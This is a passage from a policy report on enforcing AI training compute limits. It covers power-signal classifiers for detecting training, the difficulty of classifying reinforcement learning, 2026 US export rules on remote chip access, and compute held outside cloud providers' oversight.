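An outside inspector who did not trust the provider could clip a sensor around a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a single H200, sampling the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 types of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because the signal is quieter when the chip updates the weights than during the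 arithmetic before it. Every training recording was of some form of fine-tuning and contained at least one complete update. A five-second recording of a real job with less frequent updates could easily miss one.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later showed how badly such a classifier can fail on unfamiliar work. Kimpson ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published versions on recordings of a small language model reading prompts, which is ordinary inference. One version labelled 2.4 per cent of the recordings as training, and the other labelled all of them. The second version had been trained on examples of disguised training as well as honest training, which may have made it too ready to label work as training. A provider could not have told from either version which result to expect.

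A power meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. They had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility. They based the training half of the simulation on published figures and built the inference half themselves, so the false-alarm rate depends on how closely real inference resembles their model.

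### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve reasoning, is the hardest work to classify. Most of the time goes into generating the model's attempts at its tasks. This is physically inference, since the model produces text one token at a time without changing its weights. The developer then updates the weights, and the model begins a new round of attempts.

*History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 84 per cent of reinforcement-learning time for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, generation took over 95 per cent. Shares are lower in other systems. *BatchGen* (2026) reports 60 to 80 per cent, *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70 per cent, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49 per cent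 for a typical set of answers and 58 per cent for longer ones. The share depends heavily on answer length, and reasoning models produce long answers.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that, in the longer of the two reinforcement-learning stages for its 30-billion-parameter model, a typical step took 889 seconds, 770 of them spent on generation. A five-second recording taken at random would therefore capture only inference about 87 per cent of the time, and even a five-minute recording could miss the update. Kimpson counts a recording as training only if it contains a complete update, so a classifier could classify every recording correctly by that standard and still label most of this job as inference.

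This is too much compute to ignore. In the CantoneseLLM project, reinforcement learning took 1,697 chip-hours, while all the other training stages together took 327. Given the shares above, generating text used roughly 70 per cent of the project's chip-hours.

Generation accounts for a much smaller share of the operations than of the time. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if the developer trains once on everything it generates, generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. Generation takes so long because the chip spends most of that time fetching weights from memory, as it does when serving customers.

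How the rules treat generation therefore matters much more when the provider counts chip-hours than when it counts operations. If generation were exempt, a developer limited to a fixed number of operations could perform a third more than its limit, but one limited to a fixed number of chip-hours could use over seven times its limit. If the provider instead counted every hour at the speed of ordinary training, it would record far more operations than the chips performed.

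It makes sense to count text generation as training whenever the output is used to change a model's weights, as the European Commission already does for private synthetic data. The provider then has to find out where the text went. One clue is that the developer copies new weights to the generating machines after each update, whereas a chatbot's weights may stay the same for weeks. Another is that the text goes to other machines in the cluster rather than to outside users. But if the developer generates text at one provider and updates the weights at another, neither provider can see both activities.

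It is unknown how well a classifier would tell reinforcement learning from other work. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their training runs, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only fine-tuning, so their accuracy figures should not be applied to reinforcement learning.

### Many alarms, few violations

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose providers set aside every training run that has approval. That leaves 10,000 large jobs that customers have described as something else, of which 20 are really forbidden training. The classifier catches 95 per cent of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful ones:

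- true alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- false alarms: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only 19 of about 119 alarms, or 16 per cent, are correct, and one of the 20 forbidden jobs goes undetected. With Rahman and Tajdari's measured rates, the classifier would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 305 lawful jobs, so only 6 per cent of alarms would be correct. The headline accuracy does not reflect this problem, because a classifier that never raised an alarm would classify 99.8 per cent of these jobs correctly. Training runs were far more common in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment than forbidden jobs are here, making up 62 per cent of the total.

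The calculation also assumes one decision per job, while the experiments measured errors on short recordings. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute recording means nearly three false alarms a day at every facility. Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding up the evidence over time and raising an alarm only when the total was strong enough. Their method gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. Since a frontier run lasts weeks, a provider can usually wait a day for a better answer.

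Someone must also set the threshold at which the classifier raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's version gives a probability that a job is training, and they expect regulators to prefer a low threshold and providers a higher one. The regulator should choose it, because a provider can set a high threshold to avoid awkward conversations with paying customers.

### A second check

Suppose the 119 flagged jobs go through a second check that also catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful jobs. About 18 true alarms and one false one would remain, and the number of missed violations would rise from one to two out of 20. But this works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the first classifier mistakes an overnight batch of documents for training because of its power draw, a second classifier that also relies on power will probably make the same mistake.

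Heim and colleagues also suggested asking customers to describe their large jobs, comparing the descriptions with the classifier's results and investigating where the classifier was unsure. Kimpson tested a stricter version. He recorded the current in one H200 while it did only permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle), then flagged any recording that looked different. The method needs no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of recordings of disguised training, but only 0.6 per cent of recordings of declared text generation.

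The recordings have to cover every kind of permitted work and come from more than one session. When Kimpson left out recordings of prompt-reading, the method flagged all of it. When he used recordings from a single session, it flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days. Somebody also has to check that the customer isn't training during the recordings. Adding 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level made the method miss one hidden run completely.

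Kimpson's monitor would need more work before a provider could use it on a large cluster. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 alarms a day, so the provider would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips departing from their declared work at the same time. His model also had only 168 million parameters, and a company that serves many models would have far more kinds of work to declare.

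An alarm from this method means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an inquiry but may have an innocent explanation. In the example, the provider would ask the 119 customers what they were running and let the jobs continue while it checked. A company processing documents overnight could show a sample of its requests and results, while a developer doing reinforcement learning would have to explain why its weights kept changing.

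## What US rules on rented compute have tried

US export policy is the nearest working example of rationing compute through the companies that supply it. Unlike a FLOP budget, it aims to keep foreign rivals, above all China, from getting too much computing power, and none of its rules limits how much an American company may train at home. But officials have had to do much of the same work, such as deciding how much compute is too much, dividing it among countries and companies, and making suppliers find out who uses it.

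The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to chips shipped anywhere else for a company headquartered in China. Neither rule expressly covered renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Companies built data centres there that let Chinese customers rent chips they could not lawfully buy.

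### Identifying customers and reporting large runs

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist, 2024) explains that providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report, due within fifteen days, would have named the customer and given the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates, and the measures protecting the model's weights.

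The proposal contained no compute threshold, and its only firm technical criterion was that the model had "at least tens of billions of parameters". Parameter count alone is a poor guide to the compute used in training. By the usual formula, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 1.8 × 10^23 operations to train on a trillion tokens and fifteen times as many to train on fifteen trillion. Welch and Fist wanted Commerce to adopt the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was 10^26 operations for most models. A provider could at least have compared that number with its billing records.

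Commerce would also have gained the power to order providers to restrict access if a foreign customer, or many customers in one country, had a record of malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had up to 180 days to comply, and the order would have lapsed after a year unless Commerce extended it. A 180-day deadline is far too slow for enforcing a FLOP budget, because in that time the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, more than the developer's whole allowance.

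Welch and Fist thought the caution made some sense because foreign customers can often switch to a cloud company outside the United States, where American officials can neither monitor them nor threaten to cut them off. Strictly enforcing a FLOP budget could likewise drive customers out of regulators' reach whenever they could switch to a provider outside the scheme.

BIS had not issued a final version by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on which the proposal partly rested.

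### Quotas for countries and companies

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was much more ambitious. It would have required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country. BIS published it days before Biden left office.

Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries faced no limit on chips. BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and 23 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and for companies headquartered in any of these places, wherever they operated. Every other country got 790 million TPP by default, or up to twice that if its government made satisfactory security commitments to the United States.

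Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832, and its TPP with 8-bit numbers is the same. The default allocation was therefore enough for about 49,900 H100s per country.

Companies also had allocations. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), each buyer outside the embargoed group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies from the United States and some of its allies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied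 countries, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 in one such country, well above the country's own default allocation.

These rules cover two of the five tasks of a FLOP budget, setting the total and dividing it, and they show how political the division becomes. An ally of the United States could buy without limit, while most of the world could not. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and American partners, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The announcement came before compliance was due to begin on 15 May, so the country allocations were never tested.

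Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that, in the same month as the rescission, BIS issued a policy statement about cloud providers that train models for companies headquartered in China. Anyone selling chips or services to such a provider was to treat the training as a warning sign of possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting those uses could be added to the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that American suppliers may not freely trade with. The statement set no compute threshold, so a provider could not tell how much ordinary commercial training was acceptable.

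### Selling H200s, with conditions on remote users

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China itself. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS would consider, case by case, applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The volume of a chip sold to China could not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States, and buyers had to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

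A ceiling tied to American sales works like the percentage caps that Lifland and colleagues proposed for AI companies. It limits China's purchases relative to America's, but China could buy twice as many H200s if American customers did, so the ceiling would slow a rival without slowing AI development as a whole.

The condition on remote users addressed the possibility that someone other than a chip's buyer would use it, but it applied only to chips sold under the new policy. It remained unclear how the rules applied to the large data centres of Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 telling exporters to keep seeking licences for companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. It also told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they already had, "until further notice".

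### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips (RIN 0694-AK50). An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. This one came into force on 19 November, and the public may comment until 19 January 2027. BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had run Nvidia.

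The rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad if they know it gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The countries are Macau and 22 others under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

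The threshold applies to each data centre rather than each customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up the access of all covered companies at one site, or across sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Ten Chinese companies renting 80 H100s each from the same data centre would together exceed the threshold. One Chinese company renting 700 from each of ten unconnected data centres apparently would not, despite having 7,000 in all. If that company trained one model across all ten, BIS could argue that it had linked the data centres, since National Law Review notes that a digital link is enough. A FLOP budget would instead need a total for each customer across all suppliers.

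The duty to check customers falls first on the seller of the chips. The seller must obtain the data centre's know-your-customer records and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the seller needs a licence if a permitted customer will use the computing power to train or supply models for a covered company. The seller may therefore have to ask whom the data centre's customers serve.

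This comes close to the export condition that Avellar and Grunewald describe, except that it limits capacity and not operations.

The rule also covers chips that have already been exported. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to covered companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs its own licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the operator may need this licence even for chips it installed before it had such customers.

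Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The threat is strongest against an operator that plans to buy more chips or replace its existing ones. An operator that has all the hardware it needs could keep renting it out for some years, and the American government has no way to switch the hardware off.

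An older control may cover smaller arrangements. BIS reads its October 2023 rule as also requiring a licence if one covered company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. If a Chinese company rents 300 of a data centre's 500 H100s, it uses less than 5 million TPP, far below the new threshold, but the older control applies because it uses 60 per cent of the site. If the company rents 900 chips in a data centre with 10,000, its share is only 9 per cent, but the new control applies because those chips exceed 14 million TPP.

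Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The five-country requirement does not apply to buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing each shipment's parties, their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. These reports would help a regulator build a register of who owns how much capacity, but would not show how it was used.

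The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion framework, including its country groups and its control on exporting model weights. BIS, which had been allocating chips to most of the world, was now limiting the customers of one group of countries.

### What 12 million TPP allows

BIS does not convert the threshold into a number of chips, but National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s, to exceed it. In 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold is equivalent to a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s (12 million divided by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second). That is slightly below the 10^18 FLOP/s at which Aguirre would require clusters to get regular permission to run, and well above the 10^17 FLOP/s at which *A Narrow Path* would license data centres.

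At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s perform this many operations in a year of 31.5 million seconds:

760 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The same calculation makes the two allocations in the Diffusion framework comparable with the new threshold.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | FLOP in one year at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for a country, 2025 | 790 million | 49,900 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
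| Imports without a licence, per buyer per year, 2025 | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Access for covered companies at one data centre or linked group, 2026 | 12 million | 758 | 9.5 × 10^24 |

None of these is a FLOP budget, because the total work depends on how long the chips run. At the 2026 threshold, a customer could reach the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training in about 39 days. Reaching 10^25 would take a little over a year, and the 5 × 10^25 of the earlier example just over five years. Aguirre's 10^27 would take more than a century. In practice, the threshold would therefore prevent developers from training the largest models at a single site, since no developer waits five years for a training run, but a patient developer could still train a smaller model there. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would halve all these times, because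 a chip's TPP is the same whichever precision its user chooses.

The 2025 import allowance was looser still, because it renewed every January. After three years, a buyer could own 5,100 H100s. If each year's chips arrived on 1 January and ran without pause, the buyer would have performed about 1.3 × 10^26 operations by the end of the third year.

A capacity cap can also block a customer who does less computation than one it allows. Renting 1,000 H100s for one week exceeds 12 million TPP but performs only about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, while a customer who rents 750 H100s all year stays under the threshold and performs 39 times as many. BIS may not mind, because it aims to deny large clusters to Chinese companies, and a cluster's size is much easier to establish from abroad than the work it has done. But the cap would be a poor fit for a safety regulator concerned with the size of the finished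 model, since it would block the smaller training run and allow the larger one.

### Recommender systems and American data centres

A data centre needs no licence to provide computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. The system may only rank, filter or suggest, and cannot generate new content. Anyone relying on the exemption must report it to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

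This exemption makes workload classification part of a US regulation, but in an awkward form. The classifiers that Rahman and Tajdari and others tested can tell training from inference, but ranking videos and writing text are both inference, so a provider would need some other way to check that a customer's chips only ranked. The exemption is also commercially important. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which also develops large AI models. If BIS accepted a broad description of ByteDance's workloads, much of the compute the rule was meant to control could fall outside it.

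The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. According to National Law Review, the new control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip installed in Virginia has undergone none of these. A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Johor may therefore try to rent one in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point.

BIS has some reason to hesitate. A cloud company in Virginia is subject to American courts and can disconnect a customer in minutes, so Chinese developers who rented there would be easier to watch than those who rented in Malaysia. But that helps only if somebody monitors them, which the 2024 proposal to require reports of foreign training runs would have made possible.

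### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS used to tell cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not itself subject to export controls, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote use of controlled chips. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* links the bill's passage in the House of Representatives to a widely perceived gap in BIS's powers. The bill had not become law when WilmerHale published its analysis on 18 November 2026, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress ends without enacting it.

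WilmerHale infers that BIS had thought it needed a new law, and finds it unclear whether the agency has authority for every part of the rule. BIS's best answer is that it still regulates hardware. It can plainly attach conditions to the export of a chip, and it has long controlled what foreign buyers do with some American goods. Requiring a licence before a sale to a data centre with Chinese customers fits that pattern. Requiring one from an operator that imported its chips lawfully and later signed a new customer is harder to defend, because that customer receives only the results of a computation. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift.

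BIS also maintains that some of this renting was already illegal. It says that shipping chips "for an entity" headquartered in China has always included shipping them to a third country for that entity to use remotely as their main user. It invites companies that made such shipments to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". The claims are also hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice that computing services were not subject to export controls. Companies could reasonably have relied on that advice when they signed leases worth billions of dollars.

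Even if BIS wins all of these arguments, it could not use the same authority to impose a FLOP budget on American developers in American data centres, because its jurisdiction depends on an export or on something that happens to a chip abroad. A domestic budget would need an act of Congress. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill on remote access by foreign persons, would not authorise one. Mandatory reports on customers would also face constitutional objections.

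### How much the rule might slow China

ChinaTalk has estimated the rule's effect, but calls its figures for Chinese compute illustrative. It estimates that rented compute makes up about a fifth of China's total supply in November 2026. In April, using an earlier model, it estimated more than a third. Rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they account for about a third of the compute that China could use to train the most advanced models. That share is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

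The effect depends mainly on what ChinaTalk calls reach, the share of this rented compute that the rule stops. In the model, each ten percentage points of reach adds slightly more than one month to the delay in China's frontier compute by the end of 2028. If the rule stopped 30 per cent of the rented compute, China would reach a given level of compute a little over three months later, and if it stopped 80 per cent, more than eight months later. Uncertainty about reach explains about half of the spread in the model's results.

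The model behind these figures counts only installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, on the grounds that frontier training needs large clusters. It estimates a delay in compute, not in the quality of Chinese AI models, which may fall behind by less because developers can train on the outputs of American models or benefit from stolen weights. It also leaves out the rule's new restrictions on manufacturing chips for Chinese designers, which could add to the delay.

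Almost all the rented frontier compute that ChinaTalk has identified falls within the rule's legal scope. The rule could still restrict little compute in practice, because BIS may grant many licences, interpret the recommender exemption generously or fail to notice Chinese companies renting through intermediaries. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that the research group Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants. BIS could cover most of this tracked compute by investigating a handful of operators, but Epoch AI's data would miss the operators best at hiding their customers.

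Some companies changed course before the rule existed. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle pulled out of a deal with Tencent in early November after American officials expressed concern. Tencent would reportedly have leased 100,000 chips for five years. BIS had also returned, without a decision, applications covering 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have nearly doubled China's rented pool. The informal warning and the returned applications kept more than a million chips from Chinese companies before BIS had set any threshold. This approach may be effective, but a company that BIS neither approves nor refuses has no decision to appeal, which would be a serious defect in a system meant to treat all developers alike.

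The new licences leave BIS similar discretion. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and will judge each one individually. ChinaTalk found no stated criteria for these decisions. A hundred applications is few enough for careful review, but BIS has become much slower at processing licences in recent years. Delay favours the government when an exporter is applying, because the exporter can't ship without permission. It is less clear what happens when an existing data centre applies in time but BIS hasn't replied when the 90 days run out.

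Politics may matter more than any of this. ChinaTalk reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been accused of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion, and his department must now enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote. About a week after the rule appeared, President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Huang, who had stepped down amid a still unresolved scandal over diversion and espionage. ChinaTalk considers it uncertain whether Commerce will enforce the rule at all. Commerce and the Justice Department have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent a large amount of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. In early December, existing data centres still had more than two months to obtain a licence or drop enough Chinese customers to fall below the threshold.

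## Compute that cloud allocation does not reach

A cloud company can meter and stop only the jobs that run on its own machines, and it will do so reliably only where a government requires it. A budget enforced this way does not cover developers that own their chips, work spread over providers that keep separate records, or undeclared data centres. It also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with fewer operations.

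### Developers that own their chips

About half of the compute that the leading developers use belongs to other organisations. The table gives estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with 90 per cent confidence intervals. The unit is the H100-equivalent, so a chip with twice an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic counts as two.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Range | Whose chips |
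|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Almost all rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Mostly Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Almost all rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly its own group's |

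OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48 per cent of the total, and a separate company controls their chips and bills them. Most of the remaining 52 per cent is inside the corporate groups of Google, Meta and SpaceX, where the developer and the chip owner report to the same chief executive. SpaceXAI has the smallest of the five fleets, but using all of it for one model at 40 per cent utilisation would exhaust the earlier example's allowance of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in less than two and a half days.

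Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter. All except Meta rent chips out, but all five also use many themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists three main uses (cloud customers, in-house AI laboratories, and products such as search and advertising) and says that their order of size is unclear. A rule that applied only when a provider sold computing time to an outsider would therefore leave out an unknown but large part of the providers' own hardware.

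The obvious remedy is to place the duty on anyone who possesses a large cluster, instead of on businesses that rent them out. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough links, to report its location and computing power to the government. Aguirre's registration rules and the data-centre licences in *A Narrow Path* would also cover owners. There are few enough large owners for a regulator to identify them all.

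Such a rule would also keep working as the market changes. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Meanwhile, SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

A company that owns its chips has no cloud invoice recording how much compute it used. A regulator could start from the chip sellers' records, which show roughly how many chips the company has, and calculate the most work those chips could have done. For a fleet of SpaceXAI's size, that maximum would be far above any proposed limit, so it could not by itself show whether the company had stayed within the limit. Somebody would still have to check the job logs, a task Lifland and colleagues would give to auditors.

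A rule on chip owners would also cover chips that a rule on frontier developers would miss. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. Owners use much of the rest to rank videos, place advertisements or serve ordinary cloud customers, but they could use some of it to train a large model.

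### Training across several sites

Chips that train one model usually exchange results at every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. Developers have loosened this requirement in two ways that matter to a FLOP budget for different reasons.

The largest companies now connect their own data centres for training at or near the frontier. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres at once, and Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work as a single system. This causes little trouble for a FLOP budget, because one company operates the sites and its records would cover the whole run, but it is a bigger problem for a cap on the size of a single data centre.

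Smaller groups have trained models over the ordinary internet using methods such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each cluster of machines trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates with the others, so slow connections are good enough. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In 2025 it applied reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter model in a similar way. The largest such run with clear figures is Covenant-72B, from March 2026, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

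That is nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and well inside the range they would monitor. It is about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP and a two-thousandth of Aguirre's limit of 10^27. Training over the internet is therefore still a minor gap for the higher limits, but already a serious one for the lowest.

The shared ledger closes the gap for rented machines, but it fails where a provider is in a country outside the scheme, as US officials have found with export controls, or where contributors use their own machines. Technical detection also gets weaker, because each provider sees only part of the job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that workload classifiers lose accuracy when developers distribute training across providers. The remedies are mostly institutional. More countries have to join the scheme, and the ledger has to keep a total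 for each model as well as for each customer, so that contributions from several owners count towards the same limit.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three sub-problems: ensuring that monitored facilities follow the rules, preventing new chips from ending up outside those facilities, and having inspectors find the chips that are already outside. Allocation by cloud companies addresses part of the first sub-problem, but it does not cover facilities whose owners never signed up.

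They then ask how low a limit can go before each solution fails, which they call the enforcement breaking point. The solutions to the first two sub-problems still work fairly well at low limits. Inspectors can monitor chips one by one, so the number of chips needed for a violation does not matter much, and as a last resort they can cut the power to a facility. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track each chip from the production line or, at worst, halt production. Covert factories might become feasible at very low limits, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

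As sites get smaller, detection is the first part of enforcement to fail. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs an unusually large cooling plant for its building, while a smaller site needs only the kind of cooling found on hospitals and offices. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The number of candidates also rises steeply as the size threshold falls. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s.

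Koopmanschap and Barten think it is impossible to rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner actively hides it, though a site near the upper end would be hard to conceal. They admit that the 10,000 figure is based on a single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The effect on a budget depends on how much computation an undetected site could perform. The table shows how long facilities of different sizes would take to reach three of the proposed limits, at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

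| Facility | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year takes about 80,000 H100s, which are hard to hide. Reaching 10^25 takes about 800, and 10^24 about 80, both too few for satellites to detect reliably. A very strict limit is therefore much harder to enforce against undeclared sites than a loose one. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues would let nobody keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, since 16 would need five years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

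Koopmanschap and Barten put a rough upper bound of about a million H100 equivalents on the largest cluster that could be hidden in undeclared sites. They work from Epoch AI's data, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million H100 equivalents. (They call these chips, but the unit measures computing power, so the number of physical chips is different.) Epoch AI had looked only at large sites and identified the buildings that held 15 per cent of the total. It had traced 15.7 million to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this too, leaving the million or so that they use as the bound.

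The bound is loose. A million H100s could perform 10^27 operations in a month, although nobody has suggested that the untraced chips are all in one place. The data are also still being revised. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction to its treatment of Oracle's chips. The error had inflated the "other" category by around a million H100-equivalents, as much as the quantity Koopmanschap and Barten are trying to estimate.

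They propose a registry that follows every new chip from the factory, so that inspectors need to search for hidden stock only when a country joins. For that search, inspectors could use sales records, building permits and whistleblowers as well as satellites. If the search failed, the regime would monitor only what its members chose to show, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe.

### When the same ability takes fewer operations

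If a capability takes *C* operations today and better algorithms and data cut the requirement by a factor of *k* each year, then after *t* years it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C* / *k*^*t*

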